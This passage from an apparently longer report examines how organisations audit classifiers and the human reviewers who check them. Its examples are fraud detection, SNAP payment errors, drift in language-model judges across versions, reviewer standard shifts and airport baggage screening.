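### Auditing unflagged cases

An audit of flagged cases measures the classifier's precision, and an audit of unflagged cases measures how many true cases it missed. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, a paper on language models that grade clinical text, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases and hiding the system's verdict from the auditors. They also ask organisations to state how large and how frequent their audits will be, and what result will trigger action.

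At the bank that screens 100,000 payments, the flags looked the same whether detection had fallen from 80% to 50% or fraud had become rarer. An audit of 1,000 random unflagged payments would find about five missed frauds if detection had fallen, and about one if only prevalence had. These are averages, and a single audit could easily mislead. The table gives the chance that an auditor reaches a cutoff chosen to signal a fall in detection:

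| | Average misses in 1,000 | Chance of 3 or more | Average misses in 5,000 | Chance of 17 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.1 | 34% | 10 | 3% |
| Detection has fallen | 5.1 | 89% | 26 | 97% |
| Prevalence has fallen | 1.3 | 14% | 6 | below 0.1% |

With a sample of 1,000 payments, the auditor would raise a false alarm a third of the time when nothing had changed. If the auditor found exactly five misses, the 95% confidence interval for missed frauds among all the unflagged payments would run from about 160 to 1,140, which includes the original 200. With 5,000 payments, the auditor would usually get the right answer but would have five times as much work.

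Targeted samples can find more misses for the same effort. Suppose the 5% of unflagged payments with the highest scores contain 60% of the missed frauds. A random check of 500 of these near-threshold payments would find about 12 misses before detection fell and about 31 afterward. But if detection fell because criminals had found a method that gets very low scores, the extra misses would all be outside this group, and the auditor would still find about 12.

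A targeted sample also only slightly improves an estimate of the total number of missed frauds. If the bank split its 1,000 checks equally between the near-threshold payments and the rest, it would find about 32 misses instead of five, but the standard error would fall only from about 220 missed frauds to 200, because most of the uncertainty comes from the large number of low-scoring payments. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend analysing targeted samples separately from random ones. The bank could use the near-threshold sample to collect examples and spot some changes quickly, and the random one to look for unexpected misses.

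### Adding up the evidence from repeated audits

An auditor can use a cumulative-sum chart to combine evidence across weeks instead of judging each week's sample alone. The chart shows a running total of how far each week's error count exceeds the number the auditor expected.

Suppose the bank audits 1,000 unflagged payments every week. It expects two misses and allows for one more, so that small random variations don't build up. After each audit, it calculates

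new sum = old sum + (misses found − 2 − 1)

and resets any negative sum to zero. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit, here 4. In this example, detection falls after week 3:

| Week | Misses found | Departure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | +3 | 6 (alarm) |

The four misses in week 4 were no more unusual than the four in week 2. The alarm came because high counts continued. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but delays the true one. If errors occur at random, these are the average waits:

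| Limit | Audits until a false alarm when nothing has changed | Audits until an alarm after detection falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 72 | 2.5 |
| 6 | about 320 | 3.4 |

Raising the limit from 2 to 6 would reduce the bank's false alarms from one every 15 weeks to about one every six years, but the bank would detect the decline roughly two weeks later. The best limit depends on how much two more weeks of undetected fraud would cost compared with a needless investigation.

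If fraud only became rarer, the average count would be 1.3 and the sum would nearly always stay close to zero. An increase in fraud could set off the alarm even if the classifier had not changed, but the number of true flags would also rise, so the bank should check both misses and true flags. Gradual drift would take longer to detect, because the sum climbs steadily only once the average exceeds three misses per audit. A smaller allowance would catch slower declines but produce more false alarms.

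The chart works only if the errors it counts are real. Ansari and colleagues cite simulations in which a cumulative-sum method for monitoring clinical models became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more, presumably because more of them acted on its alerts and changed the outcomes.

### Flag review and ordinary review of food benefits

Audits of unflagged cases measure misses, but organisations may also want to search those cases and correct the misses they find. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated the costs and benefits of doing this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. This rate is the total of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits.

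The simulation used records from the programme's existing audits, in which state auditors re-examine a random sample of cases and interview the households again. It compared three ways of checking cases before payment. Staff could review only the specific problems flagged by an AI system, carry out ordinary reviews in order of predicted risk, or check the flags first and then carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. The AI system was hypothetical, and these were the main assumptions:

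| | Checking an AI flag | Ordinary review of one part of a case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Errors within reach | 80% of those visible in the case documents | All errors in that part |
| Chance that staff correct an error within reach | 80% | 50% |

The simulation also assumed that 80% of flags were correct. Under these assumptions, flag review can correct at most 64% of the visible errors (80% of 80%) and none of the errors that leave no trace in the documents, such as omitting income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

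Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, flag review alone brought 19 below the threshold, ordinary review alone brought 25, and the combination brought 26. Where ordinary review and the combination both succeeded, ordinary review typically cost about seven times as much. These costs cover only review time, not building the AI system. Chohlas-Wood also used hindsight to choose the best set of parts to check, and the public data gave lower starting error rates than the official figures, so real agencies might find the target harder to reach.

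The simulation kept the AI system's detection rate constant, so it did not test drift. However, Chohlas-Wood also ran a variation in which the system could detect fewer kinds of error. The number of jurisdictions that succeeded fell from 19 to 14 with flag review alone, but only from 26 to 25 with the combination, because ordinary review of unflagged cases made up for most of what the system missed.

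Staff would look at the riskiest cases first in these ordinary reviews, so an agency could not use them as an audit without adjustment. It would still need a random sample, like the one the simulation was based on, to estimate how many errors remained.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and override outputs. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to monitor it and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify how many unflagged cases anyone has to check. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*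 (July 2026), the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as decisions about public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

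## Language models as judges: when the classifier and the reviewer's standard both move

A hospital can check a sepsis alert against a diagnosis, even if doctors dispute the definition of sepsis. There is often no such check for a doctor's note or a student essay, so the right answer is whatever qualified people decide after reading it. Organisations now use language models for much of this reading. Researchers call a model that grades text against written criteria a judge, and people review a sample of its verdicts. A new version of the model may grade differently from the last, and the reviewers may also change how they grade.

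### How a language model grades text

To set up a judge, a team writes a prompt with instructions, a list of criteria (a rubric) and the text to grade. The model's reply contains a score or a verdict such as "fail", which ordinary software extracts. A failed text can then go to a reviewer as a flag. At the bank, someone chose the threshold as a number, but a judge's threshold depends partly on how the model interprets words such as "complete", so nobody can look it up.

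A small edit to the prompt can move that threshold. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) told one model to give the top score only to flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure between two. The average overall score for a set of summaries fell by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 26% of the summaries kept the same score. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of AI systems that write clinical notes, in which a judge had to confirm or reject possible errors. Changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

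A new kind of text can also change how well a judge works. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested a version of Mistral Small that gave 93% of research proposals the same score but could still tell better from worse in a set of code reviews.

### What a new model version changes

The provider of a judge may also replace the model itself. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has a scale from 0 to 1,000. The essays and criteria stayed the same, so these are abrupt changes in the judge alone:

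| Old and new version | Change in average score | Correlation with human marks, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

Correlation measures how similarly two graders rank essays, but not how harsh each grader is. A school that monitored only correlation would have thought Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly better than its predecessor, although the update lowered the average essay's mark by 133 points. A measure that also counts the distance between marks fell from 0.36 to 0.25 for the same update, and it changed clearly in four of the five updates. Sunkavalli reports that this contradicted his prediction that such measures would stay steady while harshness changed.

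Harshness matters most when scores decide an outcome. If essays needed 600 points to pass, 56% of all the essays would pass on their human marks but fail on Nova Lite's scores. Adjusting those scores using 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite failing on their human marks. The adjustment removes the average difference between Nova Lite's scores and the human marks, but it doesn't resolve disagreements about individual essays. The human marks come from practice websites, so they are a reference point and may not be correct.

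An average can also hide changes in which texts do well. Zhang and Yang compared old and new versions of three models on a fixed set of research proposals:

| Old and new version | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Excess over a repeat run of the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 0.11 stricter (not clearly different from zero) | 39% | 35 points |
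| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The last column is needed because a language model usually generates its replies with some randomness, so even the same version changes some of its scores on a second run. Gemma's average barely moved because the new version gave weak proposals lower scores and strong ones higher scores, so adding a fixed number of points to every score could not undo the change.

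The new Mistral version's failure would be the hardest for a reviewer to catch. The model still wrote explanations specific to each proposal, and when asked to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Only its scores could no longer be used to tell the two apart, so a reviewer who read a few explanations might have seen nothing wrong.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four successive releases from the developer MiniMax and found no statistically clear change in accuracy from one to the next. In most of their tests, the judge chose the better of two answers, and a judge that becomes harsher towards both by the same amount will still choose the same one.

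### How well judges agree with people

How closely a language model judge agrees with people depends on the task and on how much people agree with each other. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On one set of paired answers, the best judge's agreement with people was 0.75, while people's agreement with each other was 0.92. On a set of technical questions, the best judge scored 0.62 and people scored 0.56. One of the stronger judges also changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the two answers.

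Sunkavalli found that the average marks two trained people gave English essays differed by about 1% of the scale, while the averages from the harshest and most lenient model judges differed by 15–33%. A judge can also agree with people in general but fail on the cases that matter most. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of advice on children's health in which model judges agreed with doctors on a graded safety scale. When asked for a simple pass or fail, the same judges passed 89–100% of the answers that doctors considered unsafe.

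### Steady scores while clinicians find more omissions

An AI scribe drafts a clinical note from a doctor's conversation with a patient. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine a scribe that leaves out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's rubric has no criterion for follow-up instructions, the judge can pass the note. Clinicians who audit a sample might find more and more of these omissions while the judge's scores hold steady.

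This example is hypothetical, but a study they cite found the same weakness in eight designs of judge. The judges were good at detecting added or altered facts, but only slightly better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed. Telling them to check for completeness did not solve the problem. They improved somewhat when they had to take each fact from the conversation in turn and look for it in the note.

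The judge can itself cause the drift. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts for the scribe and keeps the one with the highest score. If the judge cannot detect omissions and gives tidy notes higher scores, the team may pick a prompt that raises the scores but makes the notes worse by leaving things out.

Abou Mrad and colleagues list three possible reasons why clinicians and a judge may begin to disagree more often: the judge has changed, the scribe has changed, or the patients are different. A fourth possibility is that the clinicians' own standard has changed.

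To see how hard these are to separate, suppose that clinicians fail 5% of notes because of missing instructions. The judge also fails 5%, but its verdicts have nothing to do with the omissions. If *h* is the share that clinicians fail and *j* the share the judge fails, then

disagreement = *h* × (1 − *j*) + (1 − *h*) × *j*

| What changed | Clinicians fail | Judge fails | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
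| Nothing | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| The scribe omits more instructions | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| More patients need such instructions | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| Clinicians apply a stricter standard | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| The judge becomes stricter | 5% | 10% | 14% |

The total disagreement is the same in the last four rows. The two failure rates identify the change in the judge but do not distinguish the other three changes from one another. A hospital whose clinicians had become stricter could therefore retrain a scribe that had not changed.

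### How people's standards move

People can change a standard without meaning to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked people to sort dots by colour. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to reject innocuous ones. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect or paid them to resist it.

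If reviewers of notes behaved the same way, they could hide an improvement. Suppose 10% of notes omit an instruction and another 20% give it only vaguely. A reviewer fails every note that omits it and a tenth of the vague ones, or 12% of all notes. The hospital then improves the scribe, and only 2% of notes omit the instruction, while 20% are still vague. If the reviewer now fails half of the vague notes, the total is still 12%. The scribe seems no better, although it omits the instruction a fifth as often.

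However, people can also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast this better-known effect, from visual search, with the widening of categories. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people identify cancerous blood cells, cites Lyu and colleagues for the finding that outcome feedback can determine which of the two effects occurs. A meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found that feedback strengthened people's tendency to say "no target" when targets were rare.

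People who review text seldom learn whether their judgments were right, so the more likely risk for them is that their standard widens. This is an inference from studies in which people judged dots, faces and short requests, and reviewers who apply a detailed rubric may keep a steadier standard.

People also change their criteria for good reasons. Shankar and colleagues reported in 2024 that people revise their grading criteria while they grade. A clinician has no reason to decide whether "return if worse" counts as an emergency instruction until they see a note with nothing more specific. After seeing ten such notes, the clinician may correctly decide that it doesn't.

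A reviewer who grades the same note differently in January and June may be inconsistent, may have drifted without noticing, or may have adopted a better rule. The direction of the changes helps to identify inconsistency. If a reviewer regrades 100 old notes and changes 12 verdicts, six in each direction, the standard probably hasn't changed. If 11 of the 12 go from pass to fail, the standard has probably become stricter, because a reviewer equally likely to change a verdict in either direction would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time.

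Counting cannot show whether the stricter standard is justified, so the reviewer should be able to state the new rule, apply it to old and new notes alike, and give a reason for it, such as patients having misunderstood vague instructions. A reviewer who has merely started calling more things "missing" will have no such rule.

Replacing a reviewer can also look like a change of standard. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, had only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI system's flags were meaningful. If one of them had taken over the audits from another, the system's measured accuracy could have changed suddenly.

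### How changed labels enter retraining

Developers use reviewers' verdicts as labels to retrain classifiers or adjust judges, so a change in the reviewers can change the system. Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, studied how forgetting might cause this. Their annotators sorted hurricane tweets into categories such as infrastructure damage, donations and rescue work, and people affected by the disaster.

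In an online test, people labelled 20 tweets, three of which described affected people. The researchers varied the spacing between those three:

| Positions of the three tweets | Errors on the first | Errors on the second | Errors on the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 and 20 | 32% | 18% | 48% |
| 9, 13 and 17 | 13% | 25% | 18% |

After the long gap, people made more errors than on the first two tweets together (*p* = 0.03, 44 responses). With even spacing, the change was not statistically significant. Pandey and colleagues attribute the errors after the long gap to fading memory of the category. But the third tweet was also the last in the list, so some people may have been tired or in a hurry.

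Like the missed sepsis cases, such errors could grow with each retraining, because reviewers who see mainly what the classifier flags would go even longer between examples of a rare category.

Pandey and colleagues proposed software that holds back tweets from very frequent categories, so that annotators see the others more often. They tested it with simulated annotators who forgot categories at a set rate. The resulting classifiers were better than those from two standard ways of choosing tweets, but not when the simulated annotators forgot nothing. They did not test the software with people, and their study excludes the problem of categories whose content changes over time.

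Even a justified change of standard causes errors when a classifier is trained on a mix of old and new labels. Suppose a hospital has 3,000 notes labelled before its clinicians decided to fail vague instructions and 1,000 labelled after. A fifth of the notes in each set are vague, so 600 vague notes are labelled "pass" and 200 are labelled "fail". A classifier trained on all of them learns that a vague note has a 25% chance of failing. If it flags only notes with more than a 50% chance of failing, it will pass every vague note despite the clinicians' new rule.

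### Re-scoring a fixed reference set

A team can test the judge separately by keeping a set of texts with human scores and having the current judge regrade them from time to time. The texts and the human scores stay the same, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge, including its prompt and settings.

Li built a monitor on this principle. After every few new texts, the judge re-scores a text from the fixed set. Like the ideal observer in the phone-screen task, the software tallies the evidence that the gap has changed. It sounds an alarm when the tally reaches a limit that keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. In one of Li's two datasets, the common method of repeating an ordinary significance test after each new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams.

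Li simulated an unannounced update by switching to the scores of a slightly more lenient model. The monitor's success depended heavily on the size of the fixed set and the frequency of re-scoring:

| Fixed texts | Re-scoring | Update detected, chatbot replies | Update detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | after every 20 new texts | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | after every 8 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | after every 5 | 100% | 83% |

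Even the largest set typically needed about 500 new texts, and so about 100 re-scored ones, to detect the update.

A stricter judge also lowers the scores of new texts, so a second monitor that watches those scores may set off an alarm first, as if the scribe or chatbot had got worse. Li's rule therefore requires another 300 texts before attributing the alarm to the system. With this wait and 200 fixed texts, the rule wrongly attributed the effect of a stricter prompt to the system in 10 of 120 runs on chatbot replies and in none on summaries. With 50 fixed texts, rare re-scoring and a short wait, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

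If the judge and the system both change, the rule identifies only the judge's change, so a team that has repaired its judge should check the system again. The changes in Li's tests were abrupt, and the method has not been tested on slow drift.

When the date of an update is known, a smaller set can be enough to detect it. In a follow-up analysis, Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five updates at least 86% of the time. The smallest update, a drop of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. The team should save the old version's scores before the update, because the provider may withdraw that version. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli halfway through the study.

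The fixed texts also have to resemble the current ones. Zhang and Yang included a fixed set of proposals chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed. The new Gemma version looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on that set and 0.11 stricter on the wider collection. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians also review fresh cases, since a fixed set cannot show whether the judge works on new kinds of patient.

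### Repeated blind cases and dated criteria

A fixed set tests the judge against old human scores, so it doesn't show whether people would still give those scores. To find out, a team can put old cases back into the reviewers' queue without marking them as old. The reviewers should not see the judge's verdict or their own earlier scores, and enough time should pass between the two readings for them to forget the case.

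The hospital with the scribe could have clinicians regrade old notes to tell apart the explanations that looked alike. If they now fail old notes that they used to pass, their standard has moved. If they grade the old notes as before but fail more of the new ones, the scribe or the patients have changed. Comparing new notes with old ones for similar patients would then help distinguish between those two causes.

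The evidence for this method is indirect. Zhang and Yang had each model grade the same proposals twice, which let them separate the effect of an update from ordinary variation. The same logic applies to people, but none of the studies of judges described here gave reviewers repeated blind cases, so they do not show how many cases a team would need or how often reviewers would recognise a repeat.

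The third method is to keep dated versions of the criteria. When reviewers change a rule, they record the new wording, the date and the reason, and the system stores the criteria version with every label. At the hospital with 4,000 labelled notes, developers could then find the 600 vague notes graded before the change and ask clinicians to regrade them. Without these records, they would see only that some vague notes had passed and others had failed.

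Dated criteria also help to interpret cases that a reviewer has judged more than once. If the reviewer's new verdicts differ from the old ones only on vague notes, and the rule about vague notes changed in March, the reviewer is following the new rule. If the verdicts have become stricter on notes that no new rule covers, the reviewer's standard has probably drifted.

Abou Mrad and colleagues make a similar but untested proposal for the judge. Teams would fix its model version, prompt and rubric before testing, and record which criteria they considered and dropped. Some evidence suggests that the record should also include the rubric's exact wording. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English rubric, the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient changed considerably, though paraphrasing the Portuguese one barely changed it. A team that changes only the wording of a criterion should therefore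 still give it a new date and re-score the fixed set.

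## Baggage screening: rare targets, inserted test images and training with failures

Old notes in a clinician's queue can show whether the clinician's standard has moved, and airports use a similar check on baggage screeners. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, partly to test the screeners and partly because people get worse at finding weapons when real ones are very rare. In the baggage experiments, researchers varied how often targets appeared or gave different groups aids with different but constant errors. They never changed an aid's errors while screeners were working.

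### What screeners do with and without a flag

At a checkpoint, a screener inspects an X-ray image of each bag and clears or stops the bag. Many airports allow 15 seconds per image. A colleague then opens a stopped bag or tests it for traces of explosive. At airports with automated explosives detection, a classifier analyses the same image and draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive. It is not designed to detect guns or knives, so a bag can contain a weapon even if its image has no frame.

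Some airports let the screener judge from the image whether a flag is right, while others search every flagged bag. Letting screeners decide reduces the number of searches, but they can also overrule a correct flag.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, report that modern aids detect 75–90% of explosives and flag 6–20% of harmless bags. Because bombs are rare, almost all flags are false. If one bag in a million contained a bomb, an aid with a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9% would raise about 120,000 false alarms for every bomb it flagged.

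Huegli and colleagues tested 98 professional screeners on bombs hidden in notebooks and other electronic devices. One group saw the devices in separate trays without an aid. The other two groups had an aid, and one saw the devices in trays while the other saw them inside packed bags. The aid flagged 12 of 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms, so about one flag in four was correct. Screeners knew the aid's detection and false-alarm rates but received no feedback during the test.

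| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged bombs that screeners stopped | 58% | 46% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners stopped | 40% | 18% |
| False alarms that screeners accepted | 13% | 8% |
| All bombs stopped | 54% | 39% |
| All bombs stopped if every flagged bag were searched | 85% | 80% |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two and the aid's 75% detection rate. The final row assumes that a search always finds the bomb and that screeners inspect unflagged bags as they did in the experiment. Screeners were good at correcting false alarms, but they dismissed about half of the correct flags, so they and the aid together stopped fewer bombs than the aid had flagged.

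The most likely reason is that most flags were false. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020) reports an experiment with 122 screeners. Those whose aid had a precision of 30%, meaning that 30% of its flags were correct, ignored about half of the true flags on difficult targets. The paper recommends clear instructions on how to respond to flags whenever precision is below 50%.

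Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed unflagged bombs to over-reliance on the aid, but over-reliance can be only part of the reason. Aided screeners stopped 54% of the bombs in trays. Screeners without an aid found fewer, so they missed at least 46%. If the unflagged bombs were no harder to see than the others, the lack of a flag explains at most about 14 percentage points of the 60% miss rate for unflagged bombs.

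In a later experiment, screeners found a much larger share of the bombs that the aid missed. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 screeners whose aid also flagged 75% of bombs. The screeners found 90–93% of all bombs, so even if they stopped every flagged one, they must have found at least 60% of the unflagged ones. The bombs were probably easier to recognise than those in the earlier experiment, because they were not hidden in electronic devices. They also appeared in 12% of images instead of 4%.

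The 2025 experiment also varied where false flags appeared. For one group, all 32 were on bags with no prohibited item. For another, all 32 were on bags that contained a gun or knife, but the red frame marked something else in the image. A third group saw 16 of each. Screeners in the two groups that saw misplaced frames missed more knives, by about 8 percentage points. Counting false flags would not reveal this danger, because every group saw 32.

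The experiment counted a knife as found only if the screener clicked on it. At an airport that searches every flagged bag, a colleague could find the knife even if the screener had flagged the wrong object.

### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched artificial baggage images. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). In a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues that used realistic X-ray images, volunteers missed 20% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 46% when 2% did.

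People could miss more targets because they have become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they need stronger evidence before they report one. In the 2007 experiment, false alarms fell as misses rose, and volunteers' ability to tell targets from harmless objects changed little. It improved when measured by *d*′, the measure used for the drill alarms. This suggests that volunteers became less willing to report targets.

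Suppose that volunteers with the 20% miss rate wrongly stopped 10% of harmless bags. Their *d*′ would be about 2.1. With the same ability and a miss rate of 46%, they would stop only about 2% of harmless bags. These would be their errors on 1,000 bags, 20 of which contain a target:

| | More willing to report | Less willing to report |
|---|---|---|
| Missed targets | 4 | 9 |
| Harmless bags stopped | 98 | 21 |
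| All errors | 102 | 30 |

Someone trying to make as few errors as possible should therefore be less willing to report a target when targets are rare. This reluctance is a problem at an airport because a missed bomb is much worse than an unnecessary search.

When Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials, participants' willingness to report targets followed prevalence, but their sensitivity did not vary with it. This is according to an abstract that the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) reposted in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. The result is evidence that behaviour can adapt to a gradual change in the cases, but not that people notice the change or could adapt to gradual drift in a classifier's errors.

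Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that professionally trained screeners also missed rare targets. The screeners inspected five sets of bags, and threats were rare in all but the fourth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. They were better at spotting threats in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite this experiment among those in which sensitivity also changed, so the effect may involve screeners' ability to tell threats from harmless items as well as their willingness to report them.

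Some misses have other causes. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses by people who knew that a target was present. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people disengage from the task more often when they seldom find anything. In other tasks, such as judging shades of colour, people may instead widen a category as examples of it become rare.

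A reviewer who checks unflagged cases is looking for rare targets, because the classifier has already flagged many of the targets. If the bank's auditor overlooked 30% of the frauds among unflagged payments, an audit of 1,000 of these payments after the classifier's detection rate fell would find an average of 3.6 frauds instead of 5.1, and the bank would underestimate its missed fraud by 30%.

### Threat image projection

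Airports use threat image projection to make targets less rare and to test screeners during ordinary work. It works like this:

1. The software selects a threat from a library of pre-recorded X-ray images.
2. It merges the threat into the image of a real passenger's bag.
3. The screener clears or stops the bag, and the software records the response.
4. A screener who detects the threat immediately learns that it was fictitious.

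Many countries require threat image projection, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. The inserted images and covert tests together raise the prevalence of threats that screeners experience from almost zero to about 2–4%.

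Some evidence suggests that this helps. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than airports that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the two groups of airports may have differed in staffing or training. The US performance data are classified, so outside researchers cannot easily check.

Laboratory experiments test cause and effect better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses of rare targets, such as having two people search together or forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

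Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets among the ordinary cases instead, as airports do. Their students looked for a letter T among L-like shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 test displays, each with a T and feedback, helped students find more of the ordinary targets. False alarms stayed at around 2% or less.

The inserted cases raised the overall prevalence to 25%, far above the 2–4% at airports, so the benefit at a checkpoint may be smaller. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

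### When the threat is not in the library

Becker and colleagues also tested whether practice with one target helped people find another. Students searched for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the test displays. When all of the test displays contained the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. In a further experiment, 80% of the test displays contained one letter and 20% the other. These are the shares of ordinary targets that students found:

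| | Without test displays | With test displays |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in 80% of test displays | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter in 20% of test displays | 66.9% | 69.9% (no clear gain) |

Eye tracking suggests that the benefit was so specific because students learned where to look but did not search more thoroughly. With test displays, they looked first at shapes that resembled the more common test target, but they inspected about as many of the 24 shapes before deciding that no target was present (16.8 on average, compared with 16.5 without test displays).

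Students improved even without feedback, when nothing distinguished the test displays from ordinary ones, so the main benefit probably came from seeing the target more often. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, especially after misses, because people don't learn from a target they didn't notice.

Letters are much simpler than weapons. Becker and colleagues think that a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might help people find weapons in general, but they did not test this. An experiment reported by the University of Illinois is discouraging. Training helped 16 volunteers find knives in X-ray images, but the improvement did not carry over when the knives changed size.

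The same limit applies when an airport uses inserted images to measure performance. A high score is evidence that a screener can find the threats in the library. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some inserted images have visible artifacts that make them look unrealistic. A screener who learned to spot those artifacts could score well without being good at finding real weapons.

Monthly scores also vary by chance. Suppose a screener who detects 80% of inserted threats is shown 50 a month, and the airport requires a score of at least 75%. The screener would fall below the standard in about one month in five. A yearly score based on 600 images would fall below it only about once in a thousand years, but it would also be slow to reveal a real decline.

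### Training people with an aid's failures

An organisation can use the same principle to train reviewers by showing them some of a classifier's errors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with a simulated process-control system and an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw the aid fail during training checked its advice more afterwards, but still not completely. Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to check less.

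*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) examined whether what people learn from one kind of error carries over to another. The 24 participants used an aid that raised an alarm when something went wrong and then diagnosed the fault. During training, some experienced faults that the aid missed, while others were only told that failures might occur.

Participants who had experienced misses monitored the system better when there was no alarm and overlooked fewer faults. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or follow fewer wrong ones. With so few participants, a small benefit could have gone undetected. Still, the result resembles Becker and colleagues' finding with letters that people improved at catching the kind of error they had met.

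Experiencing an aid's failures can reduce errors of omission, at least for a while, even if it leaves errors of commission unchanged. This helps to interpret the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. The comparison group knew that the aid could fail, so experiencing failures had an effect beyond that of a warning.

The effect of training may fade as people see the aid succeed. At the slow learning rate in the ship task, about 0.05, half of the drop in a person's estimate after a training failure would disappear within about 14 cases. The process-control experiments did not test for this fading, but the possibility is a reason to insert known errors regularly during work instead of showing them only once in training.

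### Old errors and new ones

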